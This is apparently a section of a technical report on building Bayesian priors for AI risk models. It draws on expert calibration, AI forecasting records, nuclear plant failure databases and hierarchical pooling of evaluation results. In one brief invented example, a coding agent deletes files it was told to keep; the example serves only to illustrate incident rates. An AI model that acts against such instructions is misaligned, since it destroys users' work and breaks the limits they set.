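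*Estimating structural collapse fragility of generic building typologies using expert judgment* explains that Cooke's own method instead uses calibration questions to score experts on statistical accuracy, using a hypothesis test, and on how informative their ranges are. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions with weights based on those scores. Expert 3 would get almost no weight. The weights are noisy when there are few questions, and *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation* (Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues, 2023) addresses their variance. Moderate overconfidence is also easy to miss. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of two or fewer surprises in ten questions, which would look quite normal. Unlike the lognormal model, a weighted average also can't remove an error that every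 expert shares.

The statistician Leonard Savage had a different worry, that experts who suspect the analyst will adjust their answers may adjust them first. A panel that expects its estimates to be doubled might halve them, and he thought both sides could end up on "the escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl admit that they have no strong counterargument, though they believe most experts would rather be calibrated. They also note that training has reduced overconfidence in some experiments without eliminating it. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* describes overly narrow ranges as pervasive and hard to correct. Analysts will therefore often need to correct estimates afterward, and it is safer to collect the calibration answers and the risk estimates in the same session, before anyone has computed a correction.

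### How accurate AI experts have been

The best record of this kind for AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys. In 2022 it asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were domain experts and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

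| Outcome that occurred | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU benchmark | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters did so by more. The four questions were not independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved, and someone who was wrong about that would be wrong about all of them. Multiplying the four probabilities, which gives the experts' result a 1-in-500 chance, therefore overstates how surprising it was. For estimating a bias, four questions on the same trend provide little more evidence than one.

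Superforecasters made the opposite error in another field, where they were too optimistic about a technology rather than too pessimistic. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, roughly 32 times the actual amount of about 0.01 million. Climate experts' median forecast was 0.60 million. A bias multiplier therefore describes how a group answers a certain kind of question, and an analyst can't assume it holds when the same group answers other kinds.

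The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, a regular panel that began in 2025, has produced similar misses. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming problems, would be 14% in 2026. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader cautioned in a comment on that post that the set had 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers, and each further problem moves the score by almost seven points.

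The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts may well prove too low, but nobody can score them until the year ends.

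The bias may also be shrinking, at least for some forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasting contests on AI benchmarks that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still guessed low. An analyst who applied the first year's correction to the researchers' second-year answers would have overcorrected.

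### Whether benchmark errors carry over to harm estimates

Forecasting a benchmark score and estimating a node in a risk model are usually different tasks, so the fact that experts underestimate AI progress does not by itself justify scaling up their harm probabilities. Murray and colleagues show their experts how AI systems perform on a benchmark and ask how likely an attacker with such a system is to succeed at a given step. An expert who was badly wrong about when systems would reach that score could still answer this well. The forecasting error matters if the node refers to a future date, because the expert must then guess the capability as well as its effect. The analyst can separate the two by asking for the harm estimate at several stated levels of capability and correcting only the forecast of which level systems will reach.

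FRI compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters did not give systematically higher or lower estimates. This is weak evidence, because scores based on 38 questions contain a good deal of luck, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate forecasters believe about the risks, since the true values are unknown.

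Other evidence suggests caution about applying a correction learned on one type of question to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports an FRI test in which AI forecasting systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. The result may not hold for human experts, but it is relevant because nearly every node in a risk model is conditional. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) lets an expert's bias vary with the true value of the quantity being estimated. If bias does vary in this way, a correction learned on probabilities near 0.3 may be wrong for one near 0.0001.

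Calibrating experts directly on rare harms hardly works either. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of 20 independent events, when the true probability is 1 in 100. There is still an 82% chance that none of them happens. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, that chance would be 98%. Seeing none of the 20 events is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the expert is right as it is if the expert's estimates are ten times too low.

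An analyst who can't tell whether a correction applies can put that doubt into the prior. For the stated rate of 0.001 with σ = 1, suppose the analyst gives equal probability to no bias and to a bias of 0.5. The median becomes 0.0014 and the error factor 5.7, hardly wider than before. If the second possibility is instead a bias of 0.1, as Apostolakis and Mosleh judged for the Reactor Safety Study's mode, the median is 0.0032 and the error factor about 11. The analyst therefore doesn't need to resolve doubt about a factor of two before using the estimate, but should try to resolve doubt about a factor of ten.

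That effort should go into questions closer to the nodes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with systematic tracking of accuracy. For a risk model, more useful milestones would be the success rate in a phishing trial, or the time that novices with AI help need to find a software flaw. Murray and colleagues' plan to register predictions before uplift studies would supply questions of this kind. A dozen such results could correct the estimates for the ordinary steps that lead to a catastrophe, though they would not calibrate anyone's estimates of catastrophes themselves.

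## Failure databases and operating experience as sources of priors

Nuclear analysts now rely less on expert estimates for everyday equipment failures than they once did. Even where a catastrophic accident has never happened, pumps, valves and diesel generators fail often enough to count across many plants. The combined record, known as *generic data*, supplies a prior for a type of component or event, which analysts then update with a particular plant's own record. *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies* (Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues, 1980) described this procedure, using generic distributions from the published literature.

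### From expert tables to plant records

The Reactor Safety Study had few nuclear failures to count in 1975, so its analysts added experience from other industries and used judgment to set the ranges. In 1977 the engineering society IEEE published IEEE Standard 500, a guide to failure rates, which it later revised. Many of the guide's numbers came from a survey of experts, so analysts who used it were often still relying on expert judgment. The NRC training lecture *Evidence and Estimation* gives the guide as an example of a generic source.

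Actual counts came from reporting programmes. US plants began sending component failures to the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System (NPRDS) in the 1970s. The Equipment Performance and Information Exchange (EPIX), run by an industry body called the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), replaced it in the late 1990s. INPO has since renamed the system twice. The NRC's *System Study* of backup feedwater systems takes its data on failures, demands and running hours for 1998 to 2020 from the current version. Plants also report significant events to the NRC, which has collected more than 54,000 reports since 1980.

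*Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007) turned such records into priors for the NRC's own models of US plants. It gives beta distributions for failures on demand and gamma distributions for rates. Besides equipment failures and initiating events, it covers the time that equipment is out of service for testing or maintenance, and a few special cases such as pumps that must restart. The third update (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) uses data through 2020 and was still the newest edition listed on the NRC's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* web page in January 2025.

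Other operators built similar collections. Sweden's T-Book gives failure rates for components in Nordic nuclear plants, and German operators pool their component records in a database called ZEDB. Oil companies started OREDA in Norway in the early 1980s for offshore equipment. Operators pool records because a single reactor or platform has too few machines of each type to estimate their failure rates from its own records.

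### What makes a record usable

Suppose an emergency diesel generator starts only on the second try. That counts as a failure if the risk model assumes the plant needs power within seconds, but not if it assumes the plant can wait an hour. Event reports often leave it unclear whether an event like this should count. The NRC lecture warns that plants use their own terminology, and that analysts may have to decide whether a reported event was truly a failure. Because plants don't write their reports for risk analysis, staff at Idaho National Laboratory recode some of the records before using them.

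OREDA partly addresses this problem by sorting failures into severity classes. A critical failure stops the equipment from doing its job, a degraded one leaves it working below specification, and an incipient one is a defect that will get worse if not repaired. A node for "fails to start" should count only critical failures, because adding the other two classes would raise the rate without any change in the equipment.

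The analyst also has to decide where a component ends. After a loss of power, a device called a sequencer connects equipment to the diesel generator in a set order. If the sequencer breaks, the pumps get no power even though the generator is running. Ma and colleagues give sequencers their own entry. If a plant recorded a sequencer failure as a generator failure and then used separate priors for the two components, it would count the failure in the wrong place or count it twice.

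Screening removes events that don't belong to the node. Ma and colleagues estimate losses of outside power separately for operating and shut-down reactors. They also separate standby pumps from pumps that normally run, because a standby pump's main problem may be failing to start.

Analysts have to count exposure by the same rules as events. In an exercise from Kelly and Smith's *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment: Advanced Topics* (2009), an NRC training course, a plant loses all its main feedwater twice in 20 calendar years, during which the reactor was critical (sustaining a chain reaction) for 17.3 years. With the exercise's gamma(0.8, 10.6) prior, the posterior mean is 2.8/27.9, or 0.100 per critical year. Using the 20 calendar years by mistake would give 0.092, a small error only because the reactor ran most of the time.

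The last choice is how far back the data should go. Eide and colleagues typically used 1998 to 2002, and the next two updates extended the window to 2010 and then 2015. The 2020 update dropped the years before 2006. According to the NRC, this change responded to industry comments and took account of continued improvement in performance, and 15 years still provided enough data. The argument is sound, even though plant operators have an interest in lower failure rate estimates, because a prior for today's plants shouldn't describe the plants of 1998. Many of the rarer initiating events still needed a longer window because 15 years would have included too few of them.

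Even with a moving window, estimates go out of date. The NRC updates its analyses of initiating events and losses of offsite power every year, and its component studies every other year.

### Two published priors read as data

The same course by Kelly and Smith uses two industry priors in a running example about a plant that loses grid power and needs its diesel generators. The prior for the loss of power comes from a 2005 study of blackout risk and combines several kinds of power loss. The prior for a generator failing to start comes from a 2003 review of component failure rates and gave the 0.0074 in the earlier comparison of priors.

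| | Loss of offsite power, per year | Generator fails to start, per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | gamma(1.58, 43.96) | beta(0.957, 190) |
| Prior mean (90% interval) | 0.036 (0.0046 to 0.092) | 0.0050 (0.00023 to 0.015) |
| Plant's own record | 1 event in 9.2 years | 1 failure in 75 demands |
| Posterior mean (90% interval) | 0.049 (0.011 to 0.11) | 0.0074 (0.0013 to 0.018) |

The gamma prior carries only as much information as 1.58 losses of power in 43.96 reactor-critical-years, and the beta prior only as much as about one failure in 191 demands. The US had around a hundred reactors, so the industry accumulated 44 reactor-critical-years in about six months. The gamma prior is much weaker than the industry's full record because it describes one plant, which may have a better or worse grid connection than average. Statistical pooling across plants estimates how much they differ. Knowing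 the industry average very precisely would not remove the uncertainty about one plant.

Because the priors are weak, a plant's own record noticeably affects the estimates. The plant's data have 17% of the weight in the posterior mean for losses of power after 9.2 years, and 28% for failures to start after 75 demands. Neither record is surprising under its prior, which gives at least one event a probability of 26% for losses of power and 27% for failures to start. The textbook chapter *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* repeats a caution from Ma and colleagues to check for this kind of consistency before updating their distributions with plant data.

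With so few events, the definition of failure matters as much as the statistics. Suppose an engineer reviews the one failed start and decides that the generator was only slow. The record becomes zero failures in 75 demands, and the posterior mean falls from 0.0074 to 0.0036. The plant has two generators and needs only one. If they fail independently, with the same unknown probability, the chance that neither starts falls by about two thirds. Reclassifying this one report would change the result far more than another year of routine tests.

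### What AI risk models have to work with

Several shared definitions of an AI incident now exist. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents.

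These definitions help a regulator decide what a company has to report, but they mostly sort events by severity. A risk model needs events sorted by the step that succeeded or failed. The best example for cyberattacks is MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that AI risk modellers have already used to divide attacks into steps. Jackson and colleagues say that no equivalent exists for chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

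Incident records rarely contain enough detail for an analyst to reliably assign an incident to the AI-assisted version of a node, let alone to a particular model. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop complained that historical records often show that an incident occurred but not which AI tools or capabilities were involved. Separating the AI system's contribution from the attacker's is also difficult. Public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's role even when other sources have confirmed it.

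Analysts of AI failures also have to decide where a component's boundary lies. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, because that is what people use. A failure record would then need to include the model's version, the tools it could use and the safeguards in force. If a developer changes any of these, the analyst has to decide whether earlier failures still apply to the same component.

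#### Who knows the exposure

Suppose users report 10 cases in one year, and 20 the next, of a coding agent deleting files it was told to keep. If use grew from 1 million to 4 million agent-hours, the rate fell from 10 to 5 per million hours even though the count doubled. Public incident databases supply the counts, but the hours are in the developer's logs, or are not recorded at all if people run the model on their own computers.

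Workshop participants said that logs of how people use models through developers' interfaces are useful for keeping risk models current. Using them this way depends on who has access to the logs and who has the authority and money to act on the findings. The usage recorded in one company's logs is also the wrong denominator for incidents collected from the whole industry. If that company accounts for a tenth of all use, dividing industry-wide incidents by its hours alone makes the rate ten times too high.

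For deliberate misuse, the number of attempts is a better measure of exposure than the number of users, but it is harder to find. A developer can count only the attempts that it recognises on its own service. Some nodes do not need a count of attempts. For the number of successful ransomware attacks per year in a country, the exposure is calendar time, although the estimate will not apply to a year in which many more attackers use AI.

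#### Baselines without AI

Cybercrime records are the most promising source of generic data for attacks without AI. The FBI publishes yearly counts of ransomware complaints and the losses that victims report, and insurers have claims data. Incomplete reporting affects all of these. The loss figures also need care, since the workshop participants found that damage estimates differed widely between sources.

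Even a complete loss record would cover only the last step in the chain. In the invented ransomware model, 100 attempts a year with a success probability of 0.055 lead to 5.5 payments, as do 500 attempts with a success probability of 0.011. A count of payments can therefore check the model's baseline total but not its separate nodes. This matters if AI mainly increases either the number of attempts or the chance that each one succeeds.

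Where records of individual steps do exist, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give them. Suppose older records show that attackers tricked an employee in 300 of 1,000 attempts. Used directly, these records give a beta(300, 700) prior, and the nine successes in 20 simulated AI-assisted attempts would raise its mean only from 0.300 to 0.303. A beta(3, 7) prior has the same mean, but the same 20 attempts would raise it to 0.4. The stronger prior would be right if the new attacks were just like the old ones, but the analyst is trying to find out whether they are. It is better to use beta(300, 700) for the baseline without AI, and a much weaker prior with the same mean for the node with AI.

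Choosing a data window is also harder here than for nuclear plants. The NRC can discard old records because newer ones describe the plants better. An analyst who wants a baseline without AI needs the old records, because only those can be trusted to be free of AI. But defences and criminals' methods have since changed for reasons unrelated to AI, and comparing the old records with current attacks would attribute those changes to AI too. Jackson and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as attackers use AI in ways that are hard to detect. They conclude that measuring AI's effect may eventually require uplift studies.

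#### Who would keep the records

Companies may not want to hand over the necessary data. Workshop participants pointed out that a developer who discloses a risk before fixing it could face legal or reputational consequences, and they suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith. They also wanted a trusted third party outside government and industry. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators.

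That system is a good model for discovering new kinds of failure but a poor one for estimating how often they happen, because it relies on voluntary reports and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. INPO's database is closer to what a risk model needs. It combines required and voluntary reporting and includes some counts of demands and running hours. The database is proprietary, but the NRC publishes the distributions that analysts derive from it. AI developers could similarly give classified incidents and usage counts to a trusted body that publishes only the resulting priors.

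## Pooling data across plants or AI models

To build a prior for one plant from industry data, an analyst has to estimate how much plants really differ, but the plants' records are short and differ partly by chance. The same problem arises when several AI models each attempt a task a few times.

Suppose 23 plant sites have recorded how often they lost power from the grid. An analyst could estimate each site's rate from its own record alone (no pooling), but then a site with no events gets a rate of zero. Combining all the records (full pooling) gives a precise estimate, but it's wrong for any site that differs from the average. *Partial pooling* is a compromise in which the analyst estimates the distribution of true rates across the sites, called the *population variability distribution*, and uses it as the prior for each site's rate.

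Partial pooling requires the sites to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the records, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate at one site than at another. If some sites are on a coast that gets hurricanes, the analyst does have a reason and should either group those sites separately or include storms in the model.

### Estimating the distribution of true rates

Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, used Bayes' theorem twice, first to build a generic prior from the group and then to adapt it to one machine or plant. The calculation has five steps:

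1. List many candidate curves for the distribution of true rates, such as lognormals with different medians and error factors. Give each curve a prior probability. These probabilities form the *hyperprior*.
2. For each curve, calculate how probable the other plants' records are, averaging the Poisson probability over all the rates the curve allows.
3. Multiply each result by the curve's prior probability and rescale, so that curves that fit the records well gain probability.
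4. Average the curves, using the new probabilities as weights. The result is the generic prior.
5. Update this prior with the record of the plant of interest.

The method assumes that, once the curve is known, one plant's rate carries no information about another's, and that each plant's count depends only on its own rate. A storm that cuts power to three sites at once violates the second assumption because the three events share a cause.

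*Empirical Bayes* is a shortcut that keeps only the best-fitting curve. If the curve is a gamma(a, b), the probability of x events in exposure t has a closed form, in which Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial:

P(x) = [Γ(a + x) / (x! Γ(a))] × (b/(b + t))^a × (t/(b + t))^x

The analyst multiplies these probabilities across all the plants, finds the a and b that make the product largest, and uses the gamma distribution with those values as the prior for every plant.

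*Full hierarchical Bayes* follows Kaplan's logic but uses a continuous range of curves instead of a list, and it estimates all the plants at once. It usually uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method that draws samples from the posterior.

### The 23 records of lost power

*Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability* (Kelly and Atwood, 2008) applied empirical and hierarchical Bayes to 23 records from a study of US plants between 1980 and 1996. The records contain 29 losses of power in 331.7 years. Full pooling gives every site a rate of 0.087 a year, with a 90% interval of about 0.064 to 0.12.

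The best-fitting curve is gamma(2.1, 23), with exposure in years. It has a mean of 0.09 and a 90% interval of 0.02 to 0.2, so the rates at the better and worse sites differ by roughly a factor of ten. Using this curve as the prior for individual sites gives the following estimates.

| Site's record | Raw rate, per year | Posterior mean | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 events in 10.89 years | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.060 to 0.27 |
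| 1 event in 3.94 years | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.032 to 0.24 |
| 5 events in 21.5 years | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.075 to 0.27 |
| 0 events in 26.32 years | 0 | 0.043 | 0.008 to 0.10 |

Pooling changes estimates based on short records the most. The site with one event in four years had nearly the highest raw rate, but pooling cuts its estimate by more than half. The site with five events in 21.5 years ends up with the highest estimate of all 23 sites, although four had higher raw rates, because five events are harder to attribute to chance.

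The hierarchical analysis gave almost the same distribution for the group, with a mean of 0.09 and an interval of 0.02 to 0.20. With a lognormal instead of the gamma, the mean was 0.10 and the interval 0.02 to 0.24. Kelly and Atwood say the results agree because the sites vary little. They add that hierarchical intervals are usually wider than empirical ones because they include uncertainty about the curve.

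That uncertainty is considerable here, because the fitted gamma makes the 23 records only about 3.6 times as probable as a single shared rate of 0.087 does. If an analyst considered only these two possibilities and gave them equal prior probability, the fitted gamma would have a posterior probability of 0.78 and the shared rate 0.22. The estimate for the site with three events would fall from 0.15 to 0.14, and the estimate for the site with none in 26 years would rise from 0.043 to 0.052. A full hierarchical analysis makes this kind of adjustment over every curve its hyperprior allows, including curves with more variation than the fitted one.

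### When sources differ by orders of magnitude

In their second example, Kelly and Atwood fitted three versions of the hierarchical model to failure rates for digital control equipment. The rates differed so much between sources that many of the individual 95% intervals did not overlap.

| Distribution of true rates | Mean | Median | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.09 | 0.011 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.43 |
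| Lognormal, narrow hyperprior for σ | 0.29 | 0.007 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.49 |
| Lognormal, wide hyperprior for σ | 1.1 | 0.007 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.55 |

The medians and upper limits roughly agree, but the means differ by a factor of 12. A gamma can cover such a wide range only with a shape parameter well below 1 (here about 0.24), which puts too much probability near zero, as in the small-break example. The lognormal's mean, by contrast, can be too high, because it rises so steeply with σ that even a small probability of a very large σ increases it greatly. In the last row the mean is twice the 95th percentile, so it comes almost entirely from rates that are very unlikely under the model.

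The narrow hyperprior came from an earlier analysis, with limits chosen after looking at the data. Kelly and Atwood object that it cut off large values of σ that were still consistent with the data. They suggest the median as a more representative summary when sources vary this much.

The median describes a typical source well, but it can't replace the mean in a calculation of expected harm, where a few very bad sources may account for most of the total. If the mean lies above the 95th percentile, the analyst needs outside knowledge about how high the rate could be. A panel of engineers can often supply an upper limit even when it can't estimate the rate.

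### Disputes over the methods

Empirical Bayes uses each plant's record twice, once to fit the prior and again to update it. This double use can matter a lot in a small group but hardly matters with many plants. For example, leaving out the site with three events in 10.89 years lowers the pooled rate only from 0.087 to 0.081.

Bunea, Cooke and colleagues (2003) raise this objection in *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution* against an empirical Bayes method by Jussi Vaurio. Vaurio's method chooses a gamma prior to match the mean and variance of the observed rates. In one of their tests, five plants each have five failures in 10,000 hours, and the plant of interest has none. They report that Vaurio's method estimates 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for that plant, while their own two-stage model estimates 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. They conclude that his method underestimates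 risk (is "non-conservative") when a plant has a much better record than the rest of its group.

The published figure for Vaurio's method appears to contain an arithmetic error. It corresponds to a variance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ between the six observed rates, but the unbiased variance, which the paper says the method uses, is a sixth of that. Using the correct variance raises the estimate to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, above the two-stage result. The method still counts the good plant's data twice, however. If the analyst fits the prior only to the other five plants, the estimate rises to about 4 × 10⁻⁴, because the good plant no longer lowers the group's mean or widens its spread.

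Vaurio's method also does not work if no plant has had a failure, because the data then have no variation to match. This is a serious limitation for rare AI harms, where every group may have a count of zero.

Hofer, Hora and colleagues (1997) criticized two-stage models in *On the Solution Approach for Bayesian Modeling of Initiating Event Frequencies*, arguing that the order in which analysts carried out the integrals seemed to determine the result. Stephen Hora and Ronald Iman, who both worked on the paper, had published a two-stage model themselves. Eduard Hofer later went further, saying that two-stage models used a "wrong chance mechanism", and proposed a replacement.

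Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, replied by deriving the standard formula from the two independence assumptions. They argued that Hofer's version treated the plants' rates as independent in one place and as independent only for a given curve in another. When they applied the second assumption throughout, his formula became the one he had criticised. They answered the charge that the standard model is incoherent, but not the more practical complaints.

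Vaurio and Jänkälä, in *Evaluation and Comparison of Estimation Methods for Failure Rates and Probabilities*, list several of these, including that the results depend on the range of the integrals and that, in the limit, the plants come out as if they were identical. For the 23 records, if a and b grow together while a/b stays at 0.087, the gamma distribution narrows towards a single shared rate, and the likelihood levels off at about 28% of its peak. A hyperprior that is flat over all values of a and b therefore gives infinitely more weight to nearly identical sites than to different ones. So the analyst has to cut off the range, and the choice of cut-off affects the answer. Bunea and colleagues report that different cut-offs have changed medians and 95th percentiles by as much as a factor of five.

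The lognormal is easier to handle. Identical sites correspond to σ = 0, and Kelly and Atwood's uniform hyperprior from 0 to 5 gives values near zero only limited probability. Vaurio and Jänkälä's other complaint, that the integrals are too much work for hundreds of components, matters less now that simulation software is free and fast. The analyst still has to check that the simulation has converged. In the 23-site example, Kelly and Atwood's first gamma model had not converged after more than a million steps, because a and b were almost perfectly correlated. When they described the same curve by its mean and relative spread, the simulation converged within a few thousand steps.

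Longer records don't remove the influence of the hyperprior either. With unlimited observation time, an analyst would know the exact rates at ten plants, but these would still be only ten draws from the population. Bunea and colleagues acknowledge this. They also compared their calculations with those of Germany's ZEDB database for three plants that had one failure between them. With a gamma model, the two groups' 5th percentiles for the plant of interest differed by more than a factor of three.

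### Plants that pooling makes worse

Partial pooling reduces the total error across a group, but it doesn't improve every estimate. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tested this on five types of equipment at US plants. They estimated each plant's failure rate using data from 1998 to 2000 and compared the estimate with the plant's raw rate over the next 15 years. The best empirical Bayes method sometimes had about half the overall error of the raw estimates, but it was worse than the raw estimate for motor-driven pumps at 33 of 99 plants, and in 75 of 218 cases across all five types.

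Those counts probably exaggerate the damage. If a plant had no failures in either period, its raw estimate and the rate treated as true are both zero, so any pooled estimate counts as worse. Pooling does more serious harm at unusual plants, including the high-failure plants that a risk analyst would most want to find. Gribok and colleagues warn that pooling can be especially harmful at these plants because it moves the estimate of a truly high failure rate towards the average.

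Full pooling, which uses the industry average for every plant, was surprisingly among the three best methods in the same test, even though a statistical test had clearly rejected the idea that all plants had the same rate. With only three years of data, ignoring real differences between plants hurt accuracy less than estimating them from so few failures.

A short record alone cannot show whether a plant is unusual or just unlucky. If independent evidence shows a difference, such as an inspection that found poor maintenance, the plant is no longer exchangeable with the others, and the analyst should model it separately.

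### Pooling AI evaluation results

AI evaluations have the same nested structure. An AI model makes several attempts at each task, the tasks belong to subject areas, and several AI models attempt the same tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits hierarchical models to such results. The paper claims that the software gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

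One example uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated success rates were 0.47 for coding and 0.84 for reasoning. Full pooling would give about 0.78, which is closer to the reasoning rate because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is about halfway between the two rates. Neither average is very useful in a risk model if the attacker only needs to write code.

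The example also shows how much the hyperprior can matter. Luettgau and colleagues give the standard deviation between subject areas a prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, concentrated below about 0.2. Near a success rate of 50%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. The two areas actually differ by 1.8 in log-odds, and with thousands of questions the data easily override the prior. Ten questions per area would be too few to override it. If the standard deviation were 0.1, an area's own results would then have only about 2% of the weight in its estimate. An analyst with few data who copied these settings would get something close to full pooling, and the estimates would look stable because of the prior.

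In another example, Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI agents, with ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, the models succeeded every time or failed every time. Repeating such a task adds almost nothing to what the first attempt showed about other tasks. Suppose an agent tries 20 tasks ten times each, always succeeding on nine and always failing on the other 11. Treating this as 90 successes in 200 independent trials updates a beta(3, 7) prior to a mean of 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Counting each task once gives a mean of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.09, which is the right result if the node concerns a new task of the same kind. Luettgau and colleagues avoid overcounting repeated attempts by giving each task its own success rate.

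Researchers disagree about how far to pool. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses a separate beta posterior for each prompt, without pooling. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools related topics within a subject area but treats the areas as independent. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool, also from the UK AI Security Institute, that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. The tool pools across test items but keeps each combination of model and task separate. Pilditch says the items within each combination must be exchangeable for the tool to be used, and recommends splitting them further by factors such as difficulty.

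Analysts can use the data to help decide whether to pool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted models with and without pooling across five laboratory tasks, then chose a pooled model by cross-validation, which measures how well each model predicts results left out of the fit. With only five tasks, though, such a comparison provides little evidence about a sixth.

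Pooling across developers is harder to justify. One developer may give its model better tools or more attempts than another, which raises the model's success rate for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that developers or model families could form another level of the hierarchy. This would help separate a developer's testing methods from its models' abilities if some developers also tested each other's models. But only a handful of developers build the most capable models, so the estimated variation between developers would depend heavily on the hyperprior, even if each ran many trials. And if every model fails every attempt at a dangerous task, the results provide almost no information about how much the models differ.

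### Successive model generations

Before seeing any results, an analyst expects a new AI model to be more capable than its predecessors, so the models aren't exchangeable. Partial pooling that assumes they are would treat a high score as partly luck and move the new model's estimate towards the older models' average.

A *trend term* deals with this by separating the expected improvement from the remaining differences:

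log-odds of success = starting level + slope × generation + model's own deviation

Only the deviations need to be exchangeable. The same approach works for incident rates, with the logarithm of the rate on the left side of the equation. The analyst can also replace the generation number with the release date or a measure of general capability.

*Down-weighting* is a simpler alternative. The analyst multiplies an older model's successes and trials by a number between 0 and 1, so that with a weight of 0.25, 12 successes in 20 trials count as 3 successes in 5 trials. The NRC's moving data window is an extreme version that gives recent years a weight of 1 and earlier years a weight of 0.

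In an invented example, three generations of an AI model succeeded in 4, 8 and 12 of 20 trials each. A fourth then succeeds in three of its first five. The next table gives each prior the weight of ten trials so that the methods are comparable.

| Treatment of older models | Prior mean for the new model | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| All exchangeable | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Weight halves with each earlier generation | 0.49 | 0.52 |
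| Linear trend in log-odds | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The five new trials raise the estimate under the first two methods and lower it under the third. Down-weighting helps only a little because a weighted average can't exceed the highest older result, which was 0.60, so it lags whenever capabilities are rising steadily. Down-weighting makes more sense when the analyst expects a change but doesn't know its direction, for example because the new model is more capable but also refuses more requests.

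The trend is the better choice here, but it is uncertain. Sampling error in the three older results alone gives a 90% range of about 0.53 to 0.93 for the new model, and allowing for the new model's own deviation from the trend would widen that range. A change in safeguards or in the test could also break the trend, so the analyst should compare models under the same conditions where possible.

Reliability engineers have the same problem with equipment that ages or improves. *A Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Failure Count Data* (da Cunha, 2025) presents a method for failure rates that aren't constant. For AI, trend terms and down-weighting are proposals borrowed from general statistics, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the slope or the weights.

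With only three or four older models, experts may have to supply a prior for the slope. The slope predicts how fast AI systems will improve. Many forecasters have underestimated this, so the slope's prior may need correcting even if the experts' other estimates don't.

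## Correcting incident counts for what is not reported

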